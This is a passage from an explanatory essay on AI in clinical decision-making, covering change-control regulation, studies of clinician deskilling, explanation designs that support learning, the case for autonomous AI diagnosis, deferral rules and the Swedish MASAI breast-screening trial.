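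Under US law, a manufacturer applying for approval can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and how the changes could affect patients. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. It might, for example, retrain the X-ray model every year on newly confirmed cases and release the new version only if it passes the agreed tests. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

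The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. A substantial change requires a new assessment unless the developer specified and documented it at the first one. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 15 also requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased output becomes input for its later operation. Training on accepted diagnoses can create such a loop.

If software falls outside the US definition of a device, its vendor can replace the language model behind it without asking the FDA. The agency is considering whether AI devices need a new framework, but that framework would not cover such software. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform, because flaws in an opaque model are hard to spot from outside. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring duties that don't reflect a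 product's actual risk.

A hospital can do some of this checking itself, whatever the regulator decides. It can keep a set of past cases in which clinicians and the model disagreed and the right answer later became clear, including cases where the model was right. Before switching to a new version, the hospital can run it on these cases to see whether the developers have fixed the mistake with old scars, and whether the fix makes the model miss new infections in patients who also have a scar.

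## What clinicians learn and lose

Clinicians also change as they work with a system, and a hospital can miss the change if it looks only at their assisted decisions. Suppose a physician diagnoses pneumonia more accurately after a year of using an X-ray model. She may have become better at reading X-rays, or she may just be repeating the model's answers. To find out, somebody has to test her without the model.

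### Learning, deskilling and never acquiring a skill

A clinician has learned from a system if she performs better without it than she would have done had she never used it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this difference the skilling effect:

skilling effect = *Y*(assisted until now, unaided today) − *Y*(never assisted).

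*Y* is the average outcome, such as the share of correct diagnoses. A positive effect means clinicians have learned, and a negative one means deskilling. The invented figures below show how the skilling effect relates to three other effects in the paper. Four groups of physicians diagnose similar patients at the end of the same six months.

| Physicians' access to AI | Accuracy today |
|---|---|
| Never | 75% |
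| For the first time today | 83% |
| For six months, including today | 80% |
| For six months, but not today | 70% |

The immediate effect of AI is a gain of 8 points (83% against 75%). The habituation effect, which comes from getting used to the system, is a loss of 3 points (80% against 83%), perhaps because physicians have started to accept its answers too readily. Most trials try to measure the sum of these two, the global effect, which is a gain of 5 points. The skilling effect is a loss of 5 points (70% against 75%). A hospital that compared only 80% with 75% would rightly conclude that AI was helping, but would miss that its physicians now do worse when the system is down.

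A trainee can also fail to acquire a skill. Suppose a trainee's unaided accuracy rises from 50% to 60% during a year with AI, while trainees without AI go from 50% to 70%. A before-and-after comparison would show a 10-point gain, but the skilling effect is −10 points because trainees without AI gained 20.

Learning medicine is different from learning when a particular system fails. A physician who discovers that an X-ray model mistakes old scars for pneumonia can override it more successfully, but this knowledge doesn't help her when she works without the model, and the next version may make it obsolete. Such knowledge improves the habituation effect and leaves the skilling effect unchanged.

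At the Penda clinics in Kenya, fewer first assessments triggered a red alert from AI Consult as the study went on. The clinicians may have become better at medicine, or they may have learned what to put in the record to avoid an alert. Testing them without the system, on patients whose outcomes could be checked, would help to show which happened.

### Unaided colonoscopies in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. Adenomas are polyps that can turn into cancer, so a common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems for colonoscopy mark suspected polyps on the screen.

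Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others as part of a randomised trial. The researchers looked back at examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. All 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

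The trial randomised patients' examinations but not the doctors' exposure to AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and the extra patients may have differed in ways the records don't capture. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

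Part of the fall may be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the second period, the detection rate was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it. Both were lower than the 28.4% the doctors had achieved before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the unaided comparison have already lost some skill. The figures are equally consistent with the later patients having fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection both with and without AI.

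### Results from Japan and Norway

Two other studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 Norwegian endoscopists worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. That study counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

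| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Length of study | 6 months | 3 years | 3 years 7 months |
| When they worked unaided | On days without AI | In rooms without AI | Before AI and after its removal |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not decline | Experienced: 28.3%, then 27.2%. Inexperienced: 31.9%, then 36.3% |

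Pedersen and colleagues think the timing of the tests may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have become less watchful for a while and would have recovered once the AI was gone. This is possible, but it doesn't explain the Japanese result, because the endoscopists there also worked with and without AI during the same period.

The Japanese and Norwegian studies have the opposite weakness to the Polish one, since they lasted long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary practice. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors did their final unaided examinations an average of about 17 months after their first, so normal progress could hide a moderate loss of skill. Three of these seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. After adjustment, the apparent rise in this group disappeared (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval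 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced group, the interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2.

In a Japanese study, endoscopists who already had high detection rates improved in their unaided examinations, while those with low rates stayed the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

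None of the three studies included doctors who did not use AI over the same period, so none can separate the effect of AI from that of time. The Polish result is a good reason to run a proper trial, as Budzyń and colleagues say, but it is weak evidence that AI made experienced doctors less able.

Even a real loss of skill might not matter if doctors put their attention to better use. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, call this skill reallocation. An endoscopist who relies on AI to spot polyps might put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths are dangerous. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when AI is missing or misleading. But doctors can't know in advance which patients will need those abilities. An endoscopist who has stopped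 searching for polyps will also miss the ones the AI misses, even when it is working normally. The letter recommends regular practice with AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it.

### Trainees who get the answer too early

Rachael Bedard, a physician, writes in The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026) that AI helps in her own practice but that she worries about her students and residents. Simar Bajaj, a medical student, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon, gave a reason for this worry in the *Guardian*, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026). They say trainees used to struggle to list possible diagnoses and learned from the ones they missed, but a chatbot now gives them a nearly perfect list at once. They argue that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may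 regain the ability, while one who never learned may not.

Whether this happens probably depends on how trainees use AI. He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 336 medical students on diagnosing lung cancer and varied whether they had AI during training, during the diagnosis or both. AI at either stage independently improved accuracy, and having it at both gave the best results. Only the improvement from AI in training can count as learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, also report that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study covered only six endoscopists, so differences between individuals could explain the result.

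A 2026 preprint by Fan and colleagues, which Bihorac describes, compared two ways of using AI with fourth-year medical students in China. One AI gave answers on request. The other asked students to explain their reasoning and gave no answers, much as GUIDON had made students work through a case before it criticised their approach. A week after the researchers withdrew both tools, the students tried to diagnose one difficult case.

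| What students started with | Correct diagnosis a week after withdrawal |
|---|---|
| AI that only asked for their reasoning | 24.6% |
| AI that gave answers on request | 14.4% |
| No AI | 9% |

This is the right way to measure learning, because nobody had AI during the test. The students who worked alone also did worst, which counts against the idea that struggling with a case is enough to learn from it. Bajaj and Sakran's trainee learned after finding out what was missing from the list, and a student who struggles without such feedback may learn very little.

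The researchers randomised 496 students but analysed only 389, and the missing 22% make the results less certain. If the analysis included about 130 students per group, the 10-point gap between the two AI groups would have a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 20 points. The gap between the AI that gave answers and no AI could easily be due to chance.

Dropout could also explain part of the difference. An AI that does not give answers may drive away less motivated students, leaving keener ones to take the test. Suppose about 35 students dropped out of each AI group, and 9% of those missing from the reasoning group would have solved the case, compared with 24.6% of those missing from the answer group. The gap would then shrink from 10 points to about 5.

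The single test case is a more basic problem. Three-quarters of the best group got the diagnosis wrong, and some who got it right may have done so because the AI's questions happened to draw attention to the relevant disease. Doctors can be good at one kind of case and poor at another, so a test with ten varied cases would show much more clearly whether the students had learned to reason.

### Reaching the decision oneself

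In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina suggest a possible reason why questions taught more than answers. They argue that people learn from an explanation only if they think it through, and that they have little reason to do so once they have a recommendation to accept or reject. When they get an explanation without a recommendation, they have to use it to reach a decision.

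They tested this in three experiments in which people made choices about nutrition with simulated AI advice:

- People who saw a recommendation and an explanation before choosing made better choices but did not learn.
- People who chose first and then saw both also made better final choices but did not learn.
- People who saw only an explanation, and had to work out the choice themselves, made better choices and learned.

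The second result matters for hospitals that ask clinicians to record a diagnosis before consulting AI, because this gives the hospital an independent opinion but may not teach the clinician anything. For the breathless woman, a system designed to help clinicians learn might point out that heart failure can cause both a hazy patch and swollen ankles, while pneumonia does not explain the ankles. It would then leave the physician to draw the conclusion. But facts about food are simpler than a diagnosis, and a physician with a deteriorating patient may need the answer immediately.

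Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tried to help people learn while still showing them the AI's recommendation. Most explanations justify the AI's answer and ignore what the user was thinking. To give a contrastive explanation, the system predicts what a person would probably choose and explains why its own choice differs. If it expects the physician to say pneumonia, it might tell her that the fever and the patch do suggest infection, but that the swollen ankles and the old heart attack make heart failure more likely.

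In an experiment with 628 people, contrastive explanations improved independent decisions more than one-sided explanations did, without making assisted decisions less accurate. The approach is promising for clinical work because it adds no steps for the user, but its success depends on predicting the user's mistake correctly. An experienced physician who had already thought of heart failure would gain little from a correction aimed at someone who hadn't.

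It remains unclear how well either method works with clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after using AI. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared several formats of AI explanation in 2,020 assessments by radiologists, but they measured decisions made with AI help, which can't show what the radiologists would have remembered.

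Explanations can also teach the wrong thing. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) was a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made the students less accurate, and correct ones were not significantly better than no explanation. Novices have the most to learn from AI, but they may also be the least able to notice its mistakes because they have little knowledge to check an explanation against.

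Telling students about AI's limits may not be enough to fix this. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 second-year students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through a diagnostic exercise with a chatbot. They were more accurate with its help but did not reliably distinguish its good influence from its bad. Experience alone may not be enough either, since few participants in the heart-sound experiment noticed that the AI was failing. To learn when a system fails, clinicians need to find out which of its answers were wrong, and preferably what those cases had in common.

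### Trials that could measure learning

An experiment that tests each clinician in a single session mainly measures the immediate effect. Habits have no time to form, so the habituation and skilling effects are close to zero, even if they would become large after a year. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes over repeated use.

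Longer trials can also mislead. Suppose a trial gives a physician AI for a random half of her patients over a year. If she becomes less skilled, her unaided decisions get worse and the AI appears more useful than it is. Budzyń and colleagues suspect this happened in colonoscopy trials. She also gets only half the exposure of normal use, so the trial may underestimate any growing tendency to accept the AI's wrong answers. Assigning some physicians to AI throughout and others to none avoids both problems, but this design never tests the first group without AI.

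Wang and Baiocchi propose a design they call the stepped double wedge, in which some clinicians start using AI at different times and others stop. The table shows a four-month version that randomly assigns clinicians to eight groups.

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | – | – |
| Start in month 2 | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Start in month 3 | – | – | AI | AI |
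| Start in month 4 | – | – | – | AI |
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Stop in month 2 | AI | – | – | – |
| Stop in month 3 | AI | AI | – | – |
| Stop in month 4 | AI | AI | AI | – |

The researchers measure the skilling effect in month 3 by comparing clinicians who have just stopped using AI with those who have not yet had it (the "never" group and the group that starts in month 4). Both sides have had the same three months of ordinary practice, so normal progress can't hide a loss as it could in Norway. The habituation effect that month is the difference between clinicians who have had AI throughout and those who have just started.

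A negative habituation effect can mean that clinicians have begun to accept everything or to ignore everything. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing them to find out which, because the remedies differ. If the system does harm at first and helps later, clinicians could practise with it on past cases before they use it with patients.

The skilling effect covers only the first period after AI is withdrawn. But clinicians who stop using AI in month 2 work unaided until the end. Comparing them with the "never" group in months 3 and 4 would show whether lost skill returns, which could test Pedersen and colleagues' suggestion that deskilling is temporary.

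The design gives less precise results because it divides the clinicians into many small groups. If the 19 Polish endoscopists had taken part in the four-month version, each group would have had only two or three of them, so a colonoscopy trial would need many more centres. The design also assumes that the AI stays the same throughout and that clinicians don't pick up habits from colleagues in other groups. It needs clinicians who have never used AI, and they are becoming harder to find. According to IT之家, about two-thirds of US physicians already use OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians.

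## Whether AI alone would do better

If AI keeps improving while clinicians lose skill, a hospital may eventually do better to let the AI decide alone. Most of the medical profession rejects this. The physician Robert Wachter predicts that the best care will come from doctors who use AI, and that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel, Khosla and colleagues disagree with Wachter in their *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), which makes the strongest case against joint decisions.

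### The argument for AI alone

Their argument has three premises:

1. Generative AI already matches or beats physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting the relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. Where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together, so a doctor who steps in to correct it will probably make things worse.
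3. The gap will widen, because AI is improving rapidly and using it may erode physicians' skills.

They conclude that AI alone will probably give better care than physicians with or without AI at these five tasks, and that it could be ready for "some, maybe many" areas of clinical work by 2030. The argument does not cover surgery, childbirth or other physical procedures. They also make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

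Two of the four authors have a financial stake in the conclusion. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. This is a reason to look at which studies they chose, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that they dismissed an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is a fair objection, but it applies to their own second premise too. They rest it largely on the 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, most of which tested even older kinds of AI. The premise survives mainly because the 2026 update found a similar shortfall with generative systems.

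### Evidence on the five tasks

In 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated the history-taking of Google's AMIE favourably 85% of the time, compared with 50% for human doctors. AMIE also prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. In a randomised trial cited in the essay, real patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Much of that gain may come from contact with patients between clinic visits, which doesn't require better judgment than a doctor's.

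The best-known evidence on diagnosis and testing comes from MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system described in *Science* in October 2026. It works through a case in steps, choosing each question or test based on earlier answers, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians using textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. It also reports that on more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

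*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the simulation. A case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or the AI can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the "Gatekeeper", has the full case file and reveals only what they ask for. A third model judges the final diagnosis.

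MAI-DxO is one language model playing five roles. For example, one keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% by itself and ordered tests worth $7,850 per case. With the five roles, it scored 79.9% and ordered tests worth $2,397 per case. The roles raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on average across models from several companies, but with o3 they mainly reduced the cost of tests.

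The simulation is closer to practice than a vignette that lists every finding. But the Gatekeeper answers in clear clinical language, whereas the breathless woman might not mention her ankles or might forget when the cough began. When a doctor or AI orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, though physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses found problems with only eight. The simulated patient doesn't get worse while waiting for a scan, and the case ends at diagnosis, before treatment. The study also compares AI with individual generalists, although a hospital would normally send such puzzling cases to specialists or a team.

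Becker's Hospital Review's *AI outperforms human physicians on emergency diagnoses* describes another *Science* study, from April 2026, in which OpenAI's o1 model used real records to diagnose 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital more accurately than two physicians did. This suggests that AI can succeed outside tidy teaching cases. But Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study* notes that the model worked only from written documentation, so it relied on hospital staff having already questioned and examined the patients.

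A system that does each of the five tasks well may not do the whole sequence well. *Beyond autonomy* (Bagci, 2026) describes a Stanford experiment that combined the best available AI agent for each step of a diagnosis. This combination was 67.7% accurate, while a system of weaker agents that worked together better was 77.4% accurate. The result is evidence for testing whole systems. Bagci treats it as evidence against autonomous AI, but the better system was also made entirely of AI agents.

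The first premise is therefore strong for diagnosis from information already collected or available on request, but weaker for care as a whole. Medical Economics mentions a few recent studies in which physicians did as well as or better than AI, including on cases with atypical features. M3 Global Research describes a 2026 study in which language models settled on a diagnosis too early, when several were still possible.

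### Where the loss comes from

The second premise fits the current evidence fairly well. Besides the meta-analysis, Emanuel and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. In the trials by Goh, Everett and Bentegeac and their colleagues, physicians using a language model also scored lower than the model did alone.

But human involvement causes a loss only when clinicians override the AI mistakenly more often than correctly, as the radiologists did in the knee study.

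Suppose a clinician answering yes-or-no questions corrects 30% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its right answers. If the AI's accuracy is *a*, the accuracy of the final decisions is

0.95*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*).

| AI alone | Assisted clinician |
|---|---|
| 70% | 75.5% |
| 80% | 82.0% |
| 90% | 88.5% |
| 95% | 91.8% |
| 99% | 94.4% |

If her habits stay the same, the clinician improves on the AI's accuracy when it is below about 86% and lowers it when it is above that, much as the Bayesian framework described earlier predicts. To improve on an AI that is 95% accurate, she would have to wrongly override fewer than about 1.6% of its right answers. The more accurate AI's remaining errors may also be harder to spot, in which case she would correct less than 30% of them.

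So the second premise is true as long as clinicians handle disagreements the way they do now. Some evidence suggests they could do better. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues came within a few points of the AI when they used a system designed for collaboration, and Zöller and colleagues found that physicians' diagnoses could still improve on a model's. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that many participants in experiments on clinical reasoning had never used advanced generative AI.

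Emanuel and colleagues partly attribute the loss to algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. They report that about 75% of studies on the subject find this aversion and that it is strongest among experts. It is consistent with the diagnostic studies in which clinicians rejected most of the correct advice they needed. Emanuel and colleagues also worry about deskilling, which is harder to reconcile with aversion because it comes from relying on AI too much. Both problems can occur in the same hospital, but they need opposite remedies.

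They also compare medicine to chess, where computers overtook people and then, by 2017, the best teams of people and computers. In chess, both sides see the whole board, whereas a physician who has examined the patient may know something the AI doesn't. The comparison will fit medicine better as AI systems collect more of the information themselves.

### Evidence from live care

The third premise's claim about AI is hard to dispute. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that much of MAI-DxO's improvement comes from stronger underlying models, so it should keep improving as companies release new ones. The claim about physicians is much less certain, because only one of the three colonoscopy studies found a loss of skill. A widening gap between AI and physicians on simulated cases would not prove that patients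 are better off.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects to the essay on the grounds that hospitals have spent decades measuring whether staff follow recommended steps, and have learned that better scores don't necessarily mean better care. Ranji cites the randomised trial in Kenya, in which AI Consult improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans without a clear effect on treatment failure. The trial shows that a better-looking plan may not change what happens to the patient. It can't show how AI alone would have done, because clinicians made every decision.

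Ranji asks for comparisons in real care that measure patients' health, their experience, safety and unintended consequences. To test the essay's conclusion, a trial would need three groups: usual care, clinicians who decide with AI, and AI that decides while staff carry out examinations and procedures. Researchers would count deaths, missed serious illnesses, unnecessary treatments and patients who did not follow the advice.

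Such a trial would have to be large. If treatment fails for 2% of patients, as in Kenya, detecting a fall to 1.5% takes about 11,000 patients in each group, and allowing for similarities between patients at the same clinic would raise that number. By the time the trial finished, newer models would have replaced the one it tested. A trial in sicker patients would give an answer sooner, but letting an untested system decide for them is also riskier.

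Microsoft's planned study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston is a more modest step. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. This will show whether the system can handle real patients' answers, but comparing assessments cannot show whether its decisions would make patients healthier. In a later opinion piece written with others, Khosla calls for experiments that put AI in control, which is more reasonable than calling for its adoption on present evidence.

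The American Medical Association's reply is mainly about what doctors are for. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, its chief executive, John Whyte, says that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. He doubts that anyone with chest pain wants a language model to treat them in an emergency department. The association's new framework lists human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of technology as the physician's lasting duties. (It represents doctors, so it has an interest in this debate too.)

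Whyte is right that the five tasks leave out a lot of what doctors do. But a doctor can comfort the breathless woman, explain the plan and examine her without having the final say on whether the patch is pneumonia. If the AI were reliably better at judging that, her wish for a human doctor would be a reason to keep one at the bedside but not to let the doctor overrule the AI.

Bagci argues that medicine needs AI "teammates", with people supplying judgment, empathy and accountability. But some of the evidence Bagci cites is an argument against working as a team, at least in the usual way. In one study, strong clinicians' accuracy fell by almost half when they used AI, because they gave up right answers. The clearest successes Bagci describes are tools that draft notes, including one that cut documentation time by 43%. With these tools, the clinician and the AI do different jobs, and neither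 has to judge the other's diagnosis.

### Deferral

A hospital can use a deferral rule to send each case to either the clinician or the AI, whichever handles such cases better, instead of having them decide every case together. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 X-rays, each with the AI's probability of pneumonia, the physician's unaided answer and the confirmed diagnosis.

| AI's probability | Patients | AI right | Physician right | Who should decide |
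|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 500 | 490 | 460 | AI |
| 10% to 90% | 300 | 210 | 240 | Physician |
| Above 90% | 200 | 190 | 180 | AI |
| All | 1,000 | 890 | 880 | |

The AI alone is 89% accurate and the physician alone is 88% accurate. If the AI decides when its probability is very low or very high, and the physician decides the rest, together they get 490 + 240 + 190 = 920 of the 1,000 X-rays right. That is 92%, better than either alone, and the physician reads only 300 X-rays.

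In 2023 Dvijotham and colleagues, mostly at Google, published CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system that learns such rules. It needs only the three kinds of record in the example, so a hospital can add it to a commercial model without access to the model's inner workings. On past mammograms from the United Kingdom, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two radiologists, without missing more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' work by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial models.

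These results come from stored decisions and assume that clinicians would judge the remaining cases as they did before. But a physician who receives only the 300 doubtful X-rays would no longer see the easy ones for comparison. She might become more careful, knowing that every case is difficult, or she might tire sooner. A hospital would also have to relearn the rule whenever the model or the clinicians changed. Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about deferral from their experiment with radiologists, but their calculation also relied on decisions made without deferral.

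Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol extended the idea from dividing cases to dividing tasks in *Beyond Assistance* (2025). They argued that radiologists often gain little from AI advice because they ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. They proposed three ways to separate the roles:

- The AI goes first and prepares material such as the patient's history, and the radiologist interprets the images.
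- The radiologist goes first and interprets the images, and the AI drafts the report.
- The AI handles clear-cut cases and the radiologist handles complex ones.

Only the third is deferral. The first two leave the diagnosis to the radiologist, so they save time without using what the AI could find in the image. Bagci also accepts letting AI work alone on simple, frequent tasks, and gives the example of ChestLink, software approved in Europe that reports some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. By Bagci's figures, ChestLink detects 99.9% of abnormal X-rays and reports 36.4% of the normal ones by itself. If 600 of 1,000 X-rays were normal, radiologists would have about 218 fewer to report.

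### The Swedish breast-screening trial

In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) considers the more accurate reading of medical images AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far, and cites randomised trials. One of the largest, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, the system scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

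Hernström and colleagues published the detection results in 2025. In 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the results for interval cancers, which doctors find between a clear mammogram and the next screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
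| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported reading found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower (95% confidence interval for the ratio, 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore met its aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it did not show that AI support reduced interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers must therefore be ones that would not have appeared before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, though some might never have caused harm. Results from later screening rounds should help distinguish the two kinds.

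MASAI is good evidence that an AI can decide how much human attention a case needs, but it isn't evidence for using AI alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram. The radiologists also saw the AI's scores and marks, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from allocating readers and how much from the AI's advice. A trial in which no radiologist read the lowest-scoring mammograms would test the essay's claim more directly.

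### What separate roles gain and give up

With full deferral, the clinician never sees the AI's answer before deciding, so she can't anchor on it, and she can't overrule the AI when it is right. She spends her time on the cases where she is more likely to be right, and she keeps practising without help, though only on a selection of patients. But somebody has to be responsible for the cases the AI decides, and current rules on liability and payment mostly assume that a clinician is involved.

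The drawback of deferral is that neither the physician nor the AI can correct the other on a particular case. In the example of 1,000 X-rays, deferral gets 920 right. If the errors of the physician and the AI were unrelated within each row, at least one of them would be right on about 980. A good exchange could therefore add at most about 60 correct cases, and a real team would add fewer because it would not always know whom to believe.

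Any rule based on the AI's confidence would have trouble finding some of those cases. Suppose the X-ray model gives the breathless woman a 95% probability of pneumonia because it has mistaken an old scar for infection. The rule lets the AI decide, so the case never reaches the physician who could have opened the X-ray from two years ago. The hospital could add a rule that sends every patient with an earlier X-ray to the physician, but it would first have to know that the model makes this mistake.
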